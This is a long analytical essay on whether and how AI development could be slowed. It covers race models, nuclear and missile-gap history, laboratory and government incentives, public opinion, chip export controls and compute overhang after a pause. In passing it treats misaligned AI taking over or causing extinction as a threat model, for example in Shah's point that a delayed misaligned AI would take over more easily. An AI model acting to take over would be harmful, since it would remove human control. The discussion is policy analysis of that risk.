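Their other worry, about the opponent's values, could reverse the result. The example assumes that the opponent's utopia is as good as yours. If it were worth less than about 91% as much, all-out racing would be better than full safety. But the more dangerous people think AI is, the less picky they should be about who wins. If the chance of doom from unaligned AGI were 50% instead of 7%, racing would be better only if the opponent's utopia were worth less than about 46% as much as yours.

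Grace said that her models probably weren't very good, but that they were better than the intuitions supporting an arms race. In a later article for Time, she argued that somebody can win a classic arms race, but that the winner of an AI race may be advanced AI itself.

### How careful the racers would be

The idea that competition makes AI dangerous was already well established. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had modelled a race in which every team must compete and chooses only how careful to be.

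Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, as it is in Grace's tables.

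Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk, so the expected loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that is more than 1.

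With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. The paper's formulas also cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
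| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always helps, and having fewer teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. A higher μ also helps, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins.

"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) found, surprisingly, that information makes an AI race more dangerous. Teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have more reason to take risks. The paper suggested that AI researchers at the time were close to the safest case, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

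This model can't be used to decide whether to race, because it assumes that somebody always builds AI. It differs from Grace's games in that the racers choose the risk p, and competition pushes it up. A country or company that decides to race because p looks tolerable may find that it no longer is once everyone has cut corners to keep up.

### The atomic bomb and the missile gap

A reader of Grace's essay found it very odd that she discussed arms races only through imaginary payoffs and ignored the most obvious historical case, American nuclear research in the Second World War. Some of the physicists went ahead after considering that a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone.

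*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) had supplied much of this history several months earlier. Haydn Belfield, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, wrote about people who sped up a dangerous technology because they were wrong about their rivals.

Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American programme, because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The United States spent 0.4% of its national income on the project in the peak year. But Germany decided in June 1942 not to attempt anything comparable. Its physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the labour and materials elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist in the German programme,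 also couldn't guarantee that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Belfield thought it plausible that the American project brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. Without it, he speculated, the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control would have had a better chance.

Belfield's other main case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg, the future whistleblower, worked at RAND, an American military research organisation. According to secret estimates, the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961. Ellsberg spent his first summer there working seventy-hour weeks, reading secret studies of how to prevent a surprise attack, and didn't bother to join the pension plan. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American missiles. Belfield thought the mistake had brought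 forward the build-up of these missiles by around five years.

In terms of Grace's games, these people badly underestimated q, the chance that the other side would pass. Belfield feared that AI researchers would make the same mistake. They might come to believe in an "AGI gap", in which an opponent has more than a 10% chance of being first, and call for a crash programme costing perhaps $84 billion a year. He thought the most likely version was an American project motivated by fear of a Chinese one. By the condition derived above, a 10% chance that a rival is building justifies joining in only if p is below about 47%.

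Belfield wanted people to check whether they had a competitor before racing. They could watch for top researchers who stop publishing, track large collections of chips, and follow government spending. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in their model learn how strong their competitors are, whereas Szilárd needed to learn whether he had a competitor.

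Readers of Belfield's essay raised two good objections. One reader suspected hindsight bias and argued that, given what people knew in 1939, even a small chance of Hitler having the only atomic bombs was terrible enough to justify the project. Belfield agreed that the scientists had arguably been right at the time. The other objection was that he had chosen cases that suited his argument. In a case that pointed the other way, American intelligence expected the Soviets to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, and they took four years. Belfield replied that he wasn't claiming mistaken races were the more common error. He wanted to give people an example to remember when someone told them they were in a race.

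The stronger lesson may be that a race begun by mistake can continue after everyone involved could know better, which is a reason to demand good evidence before starting one. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and according to Belfield he was the only scientist who did. The United States didn't slow its missile programme after 1961 either.

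The atomic bomb is weaker evidence about how people behave when they expect a technology to kill them. If the physicists thought the test was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, their decision fits Grace's model of an arms race, in which building is always the better choice when the risk is low. It would count against her argument only if they had gone ahead believing that the test was quite likely to end the world. One commenter even took the episode as evidence that people can hold back, arguing that the physicists had agreed on a level of risk at which they would stop.

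### Karnofsky's minefield

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022), published on the same day as Grace's essay, describes the problem facing a developer who is about to build extremely powerful AI. Moving too fast may cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly may let somebody less careful cause one, and a catastrophe caused by any one developer would endanger all of them. peterhartree recommended reading the two essays together.

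Karnofsky disliked races as much as Grace did. He would be sad to see two cautious companies speed up because each feared the other, and suggested that they share safety information, strike a deal or merge, if competition law allowed it. But he assumed that some developers would be incautious whatever anyone else did. If the cautious ones stopped completely, the others would probably end up with the most powerful systems, so he wanted cautious developers to stay strong enough to contain them.

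Karnofsky thought that a developer with powerful and safe AI could use it to do alignment research, find security holes before a dangerous system exploits them, and help governments detect reckless projects. Being ahead might then lower the chance of doom as well as decide who gets the prize. Grace's tables leave out this reason to build. In them, a developer whose rival builds AI can compete for the prize but can't make the rival's AI any less likely to kill everyone.

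The argument depends on the leader's AI being safe. Grace thought a win by the more safety-minded team would be futile if the team couldn't make its AI safe enough to avoid killing everyone, and considered this a very real possibility. Karnofsky would have agreed that such a team shouldn't deploy its system. He also warned that developers could easily convince themselves that their own AI was safer than everyone else's, and that alignment would be hard to measure. His plan is better than stopping if a careful developer can tell when its system is safe. Otherwise, the developer will have helped speed up the race without gaining a safe AI it could use to contain other developers.

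They also differed about what rival developers want. Grace's hope for mutual restraint works best with rivals who would hold back if they expected you to. Karnofsky later doubted that most developers were like this. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (Robert Wiblin et al., recorded July 2025), Karnofsky, then working at the AI company Anthropic, strongly rejected the idea that everyone wanted to slow down but felt forced to race.

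If he is right, the players aren't in a prisoner's dilemma or in Grace's safety-or-suicide race. In the version of her game where surviving AI also gives each player ten units, both players prefer building together to passing together whenever p is below 45%. Promises don't help developers who think they are in that position, because they already have the outcome they want. They would slow down only if they came to think AI was more dangerous, or if someone else forced them to.

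## Whether governments, companies and the public would act

If developers prefer to race, somebody has to change their minds or stop them. In 2022 Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the precipice*, thought that few people with the power to do either were convinced there was a problem. In an exchange under Grace's essay on LessWrong, he wrote that policymakers and the AI researchers in her survey generally found the risk of catastrophe too speculative to outweigh the gains from advancing AI quickly.

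He argued that people would act differently if they believed in the danger. If most scientists and policymakers thought the risk was high and ought to be a huge social priority, governments could spend tens of billions of dollars on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, just as they already spent that much subsidising their chip industries. Leading AI researchers would apply for safety jobs in huge numbers. Bill Gates and Elon Musk, who said they took the risk seriously, would be doing something about it, and Musk would have got further when he took his case to the government.

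These are sensible things to look for because most of them are easier than slowing AI down. A company can fund safety research with a small part of its profits, but it may lose its lead if it pauses. Shulman thought a company unwilling to spend the money was very unlikely to give up its lead.

He therefore wanted people to produce convincing evidence before asking for restraint. He thought that showing sceptics a real threat would help every approach to the problem, including giving up the technology, far more than "controversial speculation" could. He also warned that "pretending you have more support than you do" leads to bad advice about what to try.

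One difficulty with Shulman's plan is that people can always ask for more evidence. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that policymakers should stay noncommittal about uncertain future risks from AI rather than act on speculative estimates of them. Similar arguments came up in the debate over SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which California's governor vetoed that September. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, said much the same about discrimination by AI, a harm far easier to observe than extinction. The plan works only if researchers can produce a demonstration that would change such people's minds.

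Timing is also a problem. One LessWrong reader preferred to prepare for a slowdown later, because many of the people who matter would be more likely to support it after a "warning shot", a visible but limited accident or misuse of AI. Another reader thought that politicians mostly worry about things that could kill them within about five years, but that social change takes a decade or two. If both are right, campaigners have to start long before they have the evidence that would make most politicians listen.

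### What the public thinks

Grace didn't think convincing people was very hard. She couldn't remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist at Sephora ranted to her at length about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago agreed excitedly and showed her the copy of *Homo Deus*, a popular book about humanity's future, on his front seat. She tentatively guessed that the immovable sceptics were concentrated in intellectual circles near the AI safety community, especially on Twitter.

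A reader on the EA Forum reported a "wildly different experience" from Grace's. Whenever this reader tried to explain the danger of AI, friends and family thought the reader was crazy. Grace may have had a better response from strangers because they are more polite than relatives, or because Grace is better at explaining AI.

Oliver Habryka, who had feared a crowd of inexperienced advocates, sided with Grace against Shulman here. He thought nobody knew what voters or policymakers wanted to do about AI, and that the relationship between the two groups was changing quickly. He had informally polled Uber drivers and people on Twitter and Reddit, which he called a terrible sample, and a substantial fraction seemed quite afraid. Some felt AI was changing things far too fast, and others worried about killer robots. He thought people with either fear could support a broad slowdown.

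Grace had skimmed some surveys and found substantial though not overwhelming concern in the United States. She also cited a nationally representative British survey that presented eight visions of what AI might do. Only two of them, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, produced more excitement than concern. But the respondents felt they had no control over how AI developed, and some thought that technology takes its own course. People who are worried but feel helpless may not act on their concern.

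Shulman accepted that the public was somewhat worried about AI, but he thought fear of an AI takeover was weaker than the general unease. He compared these worries with those about climate change and nuclear war, which frighten people much more. Governments have taken significant action on both, yet countries still produce fossil fuels and keep nuclear arsenals.

Shulman thought the obstacle was the people who advise governments. Near the end of his presidency, Barack Obama asked his scientific advisers what to make of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Shulman, Obama concluded that he could ignore it because the threat was not immediate. Shulman argued that if politicians, their advisers, academics and journalists all think a public fear is confused and has little political force, they will put economic growth and national security first.

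Someone from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs opinion polls, offered to survey a representative sample instead of the Uber drivers. Shulman liked the idea but wanted the poll to include counterarguments, since majority support for an expensive programme can collapse once people hear about the taxes needed to fund it. He also wanted to know how people would respond to different messages from computer scientists or a government commission. The pollster agreed that wording would matter a lot, because few people had thought about AI risk and many would make up an opinion on the spot, as they had when the organisation asked about farm animals.

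Public opinion did move in the direction Habryka expected. A later commenter on the EA Forum cited a 15-point rise in the share of Americans who told Pew, a polling organisation, that they were more concerned than excited about AI. The commenter thought such a large shift was rare in a divided electorate. They also pointed out that elites can meaningfully change public opinion on subjects few voters care much about, which fits Shulman's emphasis on experts. However, being more concerned than excited is a much weaker commitment than voting for a politician because they promise to slow AI down.

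Voters might still get regulation without worrying about extinction. A reader of Norman Borlaug's essay, which had proposed deliberate overregulation, expected this by default. The reader thought AI would improve in public view over several years, and that people would demand rules about lost jobs, unreliable systems and terrorism. Such rules would be fairly easy to enforce, because large AI supercomputers are hard to hide and only a few firms make the chips.

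Rules about jobs or reliability may have little effect on the pace of research, though. Another reader, who had campaigned for privacy in the 1990s and followed the field since, said that campaigners had not yet stopped large companies and governments from collecting everyone's data, but had done better at limiting what those organisations were allowed to do with it. Public pressure may likewise restrict how companies use AI without stopping them from building more powerful systems.

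### Researchers who see a 5–10% risk

Shulman and Grace drew opposite conclusions from the same survey of machine-learning researchers. Grace emphasised the respondents' median estimate of a 5–10% chance of human extinction, while Shulman emphasised that they thought large benefits were much more likely than such harms.

Both readings can be right. A researcher might expect a 7% chance of extinction and, say, a 60% chance of something wonderful, and still want to continue, with some dread. Grace's own game supports this choice, since a player should always build if the chance of doom is below 45%, or below about 8% if extinction is ten times as bad as losing. The median answer is therefore good evidence that researchers don't dismiss the danger, but weak evidence that they would agree to stop.

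Grace thought researchers who saw a serious risk did so little about it because they were often convinced intellectually but hadn't let this affect their behaviour. She also thought it wasn't hard to help them organise. Shulman took their inaction as a sign that most of them didn't believe in the danger very strongly.

Asking researchers to make progressively larger sacrifices is one way to test whether Grace or Shulman is right. Shulman expected companies to be much more willing to let outsiders test their models, or to pay for research that might reveal problems, than to stop. If Grace is right about organisation, researchers who agree to small sacrifices should often agree to some of the larger ones when colleagues ask them together. If they agree only to the small ones, their concern is probably as weak as Shulman feared.

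### Gain-of-function research and the chip controls

People who doubted that governments would restrain AI often mentioned gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Andrew Critch, a researcher who had left MIRI for academia around 2017, had earlier suggested on LessWrong that people outside the forum could recognise the danger from AI and help to prevent it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked him how a demonstration of AI's capabilities would lead governments to jointly prevent dangerous AI "in a world which does not actually ban gain-of-function research". Wentworth's reply got 139 points. Critch brought it up again in a comment on Grace's essay and called the analogy quite weak.

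Steven Byrnes, who had been very pessimistic about regulating AI, thought research that makes pathogens more dangerous was a good analogy, and he found the subject baffling. In his view, anyone can understand why such research is dangerous. As far as he knew, it had no benefits that survived scrutiny and no politically powerful supporters. The world was also just getting over a pandemic that either came from such research or was the kind of thing it could cause. Yet governments were still paying for it, and he believed that the United States had stopped its funding and then started again.

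Byrnes thought stopping gain-of-function funding looked dramatically easier than controlling AI in practically every way. He wanted an explanation for both the failure to stop it and the expected success with AI, and could think of only two. Perhaps hardly anyone in or near government was trying to end the funding, while plenty of people would work on AI, in which case he wanted to know what caused the difference. Or perhaps policy depends largely on who happens to hold which job at the time, so one failure proves little, in which case he wanted more cases to see how often governments respond sensibly. Until somebody had a better explanation, he would be "way more cynical about pretty much everything".

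Another reader countered that the United States government was already clearly treating AI differently from gain-of-function research. In October 2022 it had restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI, a policy the reader called massive, disruptive, costly and unprecedented. The reader knew of nothing on that scale for gain-of-function research, and guessed at three reasons for the difference: AI looks disruptive to the world economy, it has more obvious uses in national security, and people find evil robots scarier than evil germs.

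The chip controls are good evidence that a government can take AI very seriously and accept large costs to control it. They also answer part of Byrnes's puzzle, because officials can easily neglect a small research programme that few voters have heard of, and AI was not going to stay that obscure. But the United States was restricting a rival rather than itself, and a government that sees AI as a source of national power has as much reason to give its own companies more chips as to deny them to other countries. The reader admitted that some of the suggested explanations gave no grounds for optimism about a worldwide ban.

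One reader of Grace's essay argued that, during the Cold War, governments passed over nuclear reactor designs that would have been safe and small because they didn't produce material for weapons. If that is right, military interest pushed nuclear power towards more dangerous designs, as well as affecting how fast it developed. Similarly, officials who value AI for national security may be willing to regulate chatbots while they fund autonomous weapons.

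It was also unclear how well the controls would work even against China. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had reportedly developed a new chip called the A800. A reader described it as just a version of the restricted A100 that followed the letter of the rules but probably not the spirit. The reader planned to follow its sales as a test of whether governments could regulate computing power at all. This was a sensible test, since a slowdown that relies on chip limits needs rules that a manufacturer can't get around by redesigning a product.

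### When restraint is cheap

One reader thought Shulman had chosen the wrong technology when he compared AI with fossil fuels. Public opposition to genetically modified crops had probably been weaker than public concern about climate change, but governments slowed the crops anyway. The reader suggested that this was because the crops were new, so governments could restrict them without large immediate costs, whereas fossil fuels were used throughout the economy and would be slow and expensive to replace. Nuclear power was in between, because countries already had many plants but could still choose to build far fewer new ones.

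This reasoning supports the view that restricting AI is easier before most companies and workers depend on it. It also means that the examples in Grace's list become less relevant each year. The difficulty also depends on what the restriction covers. A rule against training a more powerful model takes nothing away from people who use the existing ones, so it resembles a decision not to build another power station, while taking away a system that a hospital already relies on would be more like closing one.

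The reader acknowledged that nuclear arsenals don't fit the pattern, because countries could have stopped expanding them and didn't. Grace had cited the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as impressive coordination. One reader agreed, but found it depressing that North Korea got the bomb anyway. Another pointed out that five countries had nuclear weapons before the non-proliferation treaty and about four had acquired them since. That reader added that the treaty did not prevent the build-up of thousands of weapons.

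The record on nuclear proliferation counts as a success mainly because the world can survive a ninth nuclear power. The second reader noted that people would judge the same record very differently if the first use of a bomb ignited the atmosphere. If a single unaligned AGI is enough to kill everyone, a treaty that lets four more countries build one has failed completely. But a treaty that held the number down for decades could still be very useful to somebody who wants only a temporary delay.

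Other readers offered examples that were even less like a deliberate slowdown. One said that fusion research had slowed to a crawl in the 1970s, that electric cars had been delayed by a century, and that the space industry was only now catching up to its level of fifty years earlier. These cases show that progress is not automatic. But electric cars were not delayed because people feared a catastrophe, so the examples are weak evidence of whether people can deliberately stop something dangerous.

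On social pressure, one reader recalled telling Yudkowsky in July 2021 that it would help if people could make capabilities research, or perhaps gain-of-function research, "really cringe", and Yudkowsky answering that human psychology doesn't work that way. The reader later disagreed, because it was easy to imagine a society in which genetically engineering people seemed cool and exciting, while in ours it is embarrassing. So the stigma comes partly from culture, though nobody in the discussion explained how to create such a stigma on purpose.

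Evidence that governments can regulate a technology does not show that they would slow AI. A government might use its powers over AI to protect privacy or stop fraud without changing the pace of research. Brundage made a related point when he wrote that many of Grace's arguments corrected misconceptions about AI policy in general, not about slowing AI in particular.

Another reader noticed that societies had mostly banned the technologies on Grace's list without investing much in ways to pursue them safely, so the list doesn't support the hope that a government that slows AI will also fund the research meant to happen during the delay.

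### Convincing ten laboratory leaders

Grace suspected that a slowdown might not need the public or governments. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories that the danger was "a massive deal, worth prioritizing" would produce a decent slowdown, though she said she didn't have much evidence for this.

Shulman was much less hopeful about the companies in 2022. Most companies and most of their employees seemed not to believe in the risk much, and they devoted virtually no resources to it. A few significant companies made more effort on safety, but he thought the people with the most power there were still extremely keen to race to the front. He expected them to keep racing until they were close to catastrophe or governments were worried enough to coordinate a slowdown.

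A reader asked why such capable people would think this way, and doubted that wanting status or money fully explained it. Shulman replied that they had some fairly credible arguments, especially if they thought the risk was low. A company controlled by a non-profit board, or one with many staff working on alignment, could honestly say it was more responsible than its rivals. If it stayed ahead, it would also have far more money and expertise to promote its values later. Those who feared a Chinese dictatorship more than AI could add that Chinese developers had so far shown even less interest in safety.

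Persuading these leaders that AI is dangerous would not necessarily persuade them to stop. A leader who thinks their company is the most careful may try harder to win after learning how bad a careless winner would be. Grace's guess therefore has to mean that leaders accept both the danger and the claim that slowing down would reduce it.

In later comments on the EA Forum, written by January 2026, Shulman wrote that some leaders who had already accepted the danger were developing advanced AI anyway. He named Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who he said put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more. He didn't think this was simple hypocrisy. Shulman himself put the chance of disaster above 10% but wouldn't want a permanent ban, and he noted that not even Yudkowsky wanted one.

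His explanation was that a company considers only the danger it adds to what its rivals are already creating. In an invented example that uses the scale of Grace's games, ten equal companies each have a 10% chance of building AGI first. Each company gains ten units if it wins and loses ten if humanity goes extinct. If one company skips some safety tests, its chance of winning rises to 15%, and the risk of extinction rises by one percentage point. On average, it gains half a unit from the better chance of winning and loses only a tenth of a unit from the added risk, so it skips the tests. When the other nine do the same, each company's chance of winning returns to 10%, but the risk of extinction has risen by ten points, which leaves each company about one unit worse off than when they were all careful.

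The same choice then comes up again with a higher starting risk. Shulman thought that a series of small steps could take companies to levels of danger they themselves considered very high, because each step looked minor compared with the risk from everyone else. The least worried developer makes this worse, because the others compare their own risk with the high level it sets. People also tend to believe that their competitors are at least as dangerous as they are, which makes the next step easier to justify.

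Commercial pressure is part of the reason AI companies may accept more risk. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money selling access to them while a competitor earns a 50% margin, so its leaders may think they must accept a small increase in global risk to avoid bankruptcy. Fear of a rival's power can have the same effect. Shulman wrote that Musk had helped found and fund OpenAI largely because he feared what Google's leaders would do if they controlled AGI.

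This is a problem for Grace's argument, because some of the leaders she hoped to convince were already convinced and carried on anyway. But she was guessing about ten leaders, not two. Ten leaders who were all convinced, and knew the others were too, might be able to agree on a limit, so none of them would have to stop alone and lose. Shulman gave this idea some support. He thought most company leaders who really expected to build AGI would like to take a year or two for safety testing when they got close, if they didn't have to worry about competition.

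Shulman's view is fairly compatible with Karnofsky's denial that everyone was racing reluctantly, because Shulman was describing only leaders who took AGI seriously. He agreed that most heads of the largest technology companies saw AI purely as a business and didn't believe in AGI. An agreement among the leaders who did believe in it wouldn't restrain the others, and Grace's ten would have to include several of those others.

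Shulman thought worried leaders wanted more caution than competition allowed. Such a leader might call for everyone to slow down together, or halt some work for a few weeks after a frightening test, and race the rest of the time. Either would be consistent with his account. A lasting slowdown would favour Grace's view if several close rivals joined it because their leaders were worried, without a government forcing them to.

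The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 was addressed to all laboratories, but Shulman argued that in practice it applied only to the leading American laboratory at the time. Even if that laboratory had complied, he said, China would have kept trying to catch up in chip-making, and its AI companies would have kept improving their algorithms, where he noted they had since partly closed the gap. The letter was therefore a poor test of what ten worried leaders could do together, because only one of them would have paused while the rest caught up.

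### What governments would have to believe

Shulman thought the American and Chinese governments were able to stop their own companies from carelessly building AI that might overthrow the government. To do so, they would have to believe the risk was serious and want to make it a priority, and he expected both to depend on scientific and political work. This supports Grace's case for publicity more than his original reply might suggest, since politicians have to hear about the evidence before it can change a law.

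Competition between the two countries makes the task harder, because a government needs to be much more worried to restrain its companies when a foreign rival may press ahead. In Grace's original game, a country that is certain the other will hold back should do the same if the chance of doom is above 45%, but if it is certain the other will build, it should hold back only if the chance is above 90%. Evidence that would justify a joint halt may therefore be much too weak to justify stopping alone.

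For this reason, Shulman wanted campaigners to ask for an agreement between states, with each government regulating its own companies to match, rather than a pause by the United States alone. He was replying to someone who thought activists should demand a pause without first weakening the demand. He agreed that they should ask for everything they wanted, but thought this meant asking for the international agreement.

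He compared an American pause to NATO giving up all its nuclear weapons at once, which would leave it open to nuclear blackmail by Russia and China. A country can safely scrap some nuclear weapons as a gesture of good faith, because a fairly small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. He thought giving up a lead in AI would be a much greater loss, because that lead might later give the country time to be careful.

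The comparison is a little unfair to people who want a short pause, because a country can resume training its models more easily than it can rebuild an arsenal. More generally, Shulman advised considering what happens if a campaign gets only part of what it asks for. He thought an agreement including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council was certainly possible, but failure was also extremely plausible. A campaign that wins an American pause but not the treaty could leave the two countries evenly matched, and each would then need to be about 90% sure of disaster before it would stop alone.

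## Whether delay would make AI safer

Even if governments or companies agreed to slow AI, they might delay it by only a year or two. Grace allowed that huge efforts might gain only that much time, but gave four reasons why they could still be worthwhile.

Safety research and policy work would continue during the delay, along with other efforts to improve the situation. A year gives the world eight billion person-years, so using even a tiny part of it well could help. If the main danger is that certain countries can't cooperate, each extra year is another chance for that to change, since geopolitics changes often. Public opinion can change faster still, as it did when COVID was spreading in February 2020, so people who win one year of delay may win more. Finally, Grace thought it generally better to meet your doom after a couple of years of random events than today.

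The strength of the argument about public opinion depends on how often one delay leads to another. If each year of delay gives campaigners a 50% chance of winning one more, a one-year delay grows to two years on average. At 80% it grows to five, but at 10% it grows to barely more than one. In 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the survey of AI researchers that Grace cited, analyzed about twenty factors that bear on slowing AI. He agreed that delay gives campaigners time to win further delay, but thought this would lengthen the original delay only slightly.

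The argument about random events is strongest for people who think extinction is likely. If the chance of extinction is 90%, surprises can lower it far more than they can raise it, and at 5% the opposite is true. Grace's own estimate was much closer to 5%, so by that estimate this is one of her weaker reasons.

Her point about research is the strongest of the four, provided alignment research doesn't slow down too. Stein-Perlman noted that slowing AI progress and alignment research equally would be almost useless, though it would still give people more time to understand and regulate AI.

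### Shah's objections

In comments on a draft of Grace's essay, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah set aside whether a slowdown was feasible and gave two major reasons to doubt that it would help, and a third that applied to him personally.

Shah's first reason was overhang, the hardware and know-how that accumulate while nobody is using them to build more powerful AI. Computers get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient every year. If a misaligned AI appears in 2035 instead of 2030, it will have more computers to run on and need less computing power for each task, so taking over will be easier. He compared this to the saying that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months.

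Shah also expected a slowdown to burden careful developers the most. Several people had already made this point, but he gave a more specific example. Public pressure might lead to limits on computing power for companies that say they are building AGI and employ safety teams. Companies that dismiss talk of AGI and say they only make powerful tools might escape the limits while doing much the same work. A regulator could avoid this mistake by basing the rules on the size of a training run instead of the company's stated purpose.

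His personal reason was that he had limited resources and thought good alignment techniques were a better use of them than trying to prevent AGI. Larsen and colleagues had urged many researchers to make the opposite choice. A reader of Grace's essay argued more generally that if doubling the speed of safety research takes fewer resources than halving the speed of AI progress, people with limited resources should always choose the former. The reader added that speeding up safety research also makes no enemies in the AI industry.

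This is correct if all that matters is how much safety research people finish before AGI arrives. But adding researchers doesn't give governments more time to reach an agreement or the public more time to change its mind, so the comparison leaves out most of Grace's reasons.

### How a pause builds an overhang

People also use "overhang" for the related problem that AI may improve very suddenly when a pause ends. Suppose every developer stops training larger models for two years, but chip makers and researchers carry on as usual. Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the computing power developers use to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If the power available to them keeps growing at that rate, it will be 16 times as great after two years.

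Better algorithms add to this. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given standard was halving about every eight months. At that rate, each unit of computing power does eight times as much after two years. A developer that resumes work can then train a model with 128 times (16 × 8) the effective computing power of the last one.

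The size of the jump depends a lot on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody knows precisely. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every five to fourteen months. The total increase over the pause is about 52 times if the halving takes fourteen months, and about 450 times if it takes five.

After a two-year pause, developers may jump straight to 128 times today's effective computing power, instead of getting there gradually and giving people two years to see intermediate models. The pause may not delay the most dangerous systems either. If AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective computing power, developers would reach that level in about 34 months at these growth rates with or without the pause, because hardware and algorithms would keep improving. The next table shows what happens if the pause also restricts chips or research.

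| What happens during a two-year pause in training | Hardware | Algorithms | Combined increase | Delay to a system needing 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research continue as usual | 16× | 8× | 128× | None |
| Available chips stay constant, research continues | 1× | 8× | 8× | 14 months |
| Chips continue, research stops | 16× | 1× | 16× | 10 months |
| Both continue at half the usual rate | 4× | 2.8× | 11× | 12 months |
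| Both stop | 1× | 1× | None | 24 months |

A pause that limits only the size of training runs therefore delays systems that are nearly within reach, but does little to delay more distant ones. To delay those, it has to limit what developers need to build them, such as chips and research. Limits on research would probably be harder to enforce than limits on chips, because a few people with good ideas are easy to miss. One reader of Grace's essay thought this was a serious weakness in any plan based on chips. The reader argued that the biggest improvements came from basic research on algorithms, and that new designs might soon let a single graphics card train a model like GPT-3.

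The example makes overhang look worse than it probably is. It assumes that researchers improve algorithms just as quickly when they can't train large models to test their ideas, and that investors keep buying chips that might go unused for their main purpose. It also assumes that a developer can use all the new hardware at once. Stein-Perlman had the impression that companies could not scale up simply by spending more, though he said he didn't fully understand why.

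He gave a similar example in which a developer would normally multiply its training compute by ten each year, but a rule limits it to doubling. If the rule ends and rapid growth is technically possible, the developer's compute will grow by much more than ten times a year until it has mostly caught up with where it would have been. It won't catch up completely, because some of the normal growth would have come from earlier progress in AI, which the rule prevented. If the rule stays in force and the developer can't evade it, the overhang never causes a jump.

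Gan's model of an AI company also suggests a milder effect. It covers the period from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Quadrupling the computing power spent on research only doubles research speed. In the model, a company that pauses for a year at the start and then returns to its usual habits needs about 11 more months, so it finishes about five months late instead of twelve. It also passes through the dangerous period much faster than it would have without the pause.

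But a company doesn't have to use its extra computing power to catch up. In the same model, a company normally spends half of its computing power on making AI more capable. After a year's pause, it can follow the original path at the original speed with only an eighth of its computing power, which frees three eighths for safety research or customers. Overhang can therefore make a delay more useful, as long as something stops the company from spending all the extra computing power on going faster.

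Grace had considered the opposite policy, going faster now. If people build whatever they can as soon as they can, progress may be smoother, with nobody able to pull far ahead suddenly and the public knowing more accurately what AI can do. If the money available for hardware grows by a fixed amount each year, using it early may also force developers to slow down later. She thought these arguments could go either way and knew of no decisive analysis. Stein-Perlman was more doubtful about speeding up, because it usually brings powerful AI closer without adding time just before it arrives.

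### Slowing down now or later

The LessWrong reader who wanted to prepare for a slowdown after a warning shot, apparently a user called Mauricio, also expected extra time to be more useful later. He guessed that a year of safety research with quite advanced AI might be worth ten years with the systems of 2022, because researchers could test their ideas and would know better which kinds of system mattered.

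Grace had made part of this argument in her essay. A leader can slow down only so much before competitors overtake it, so it may do better to wait and slow down when safety research is most effective.

Estimates from 2026 suggest that the leading country could not pause for long before a rival caught up. According to Gan, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project put the country's lead at four to eight months, and thought its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if it stopped. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone is also overtaken after about 12 months, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the model takes a 12-month catch-up time as one of its targets. If a year is roughly right, a leader that stops on its own for a year in 2026 will have no lead left to use for a pause in 2028.

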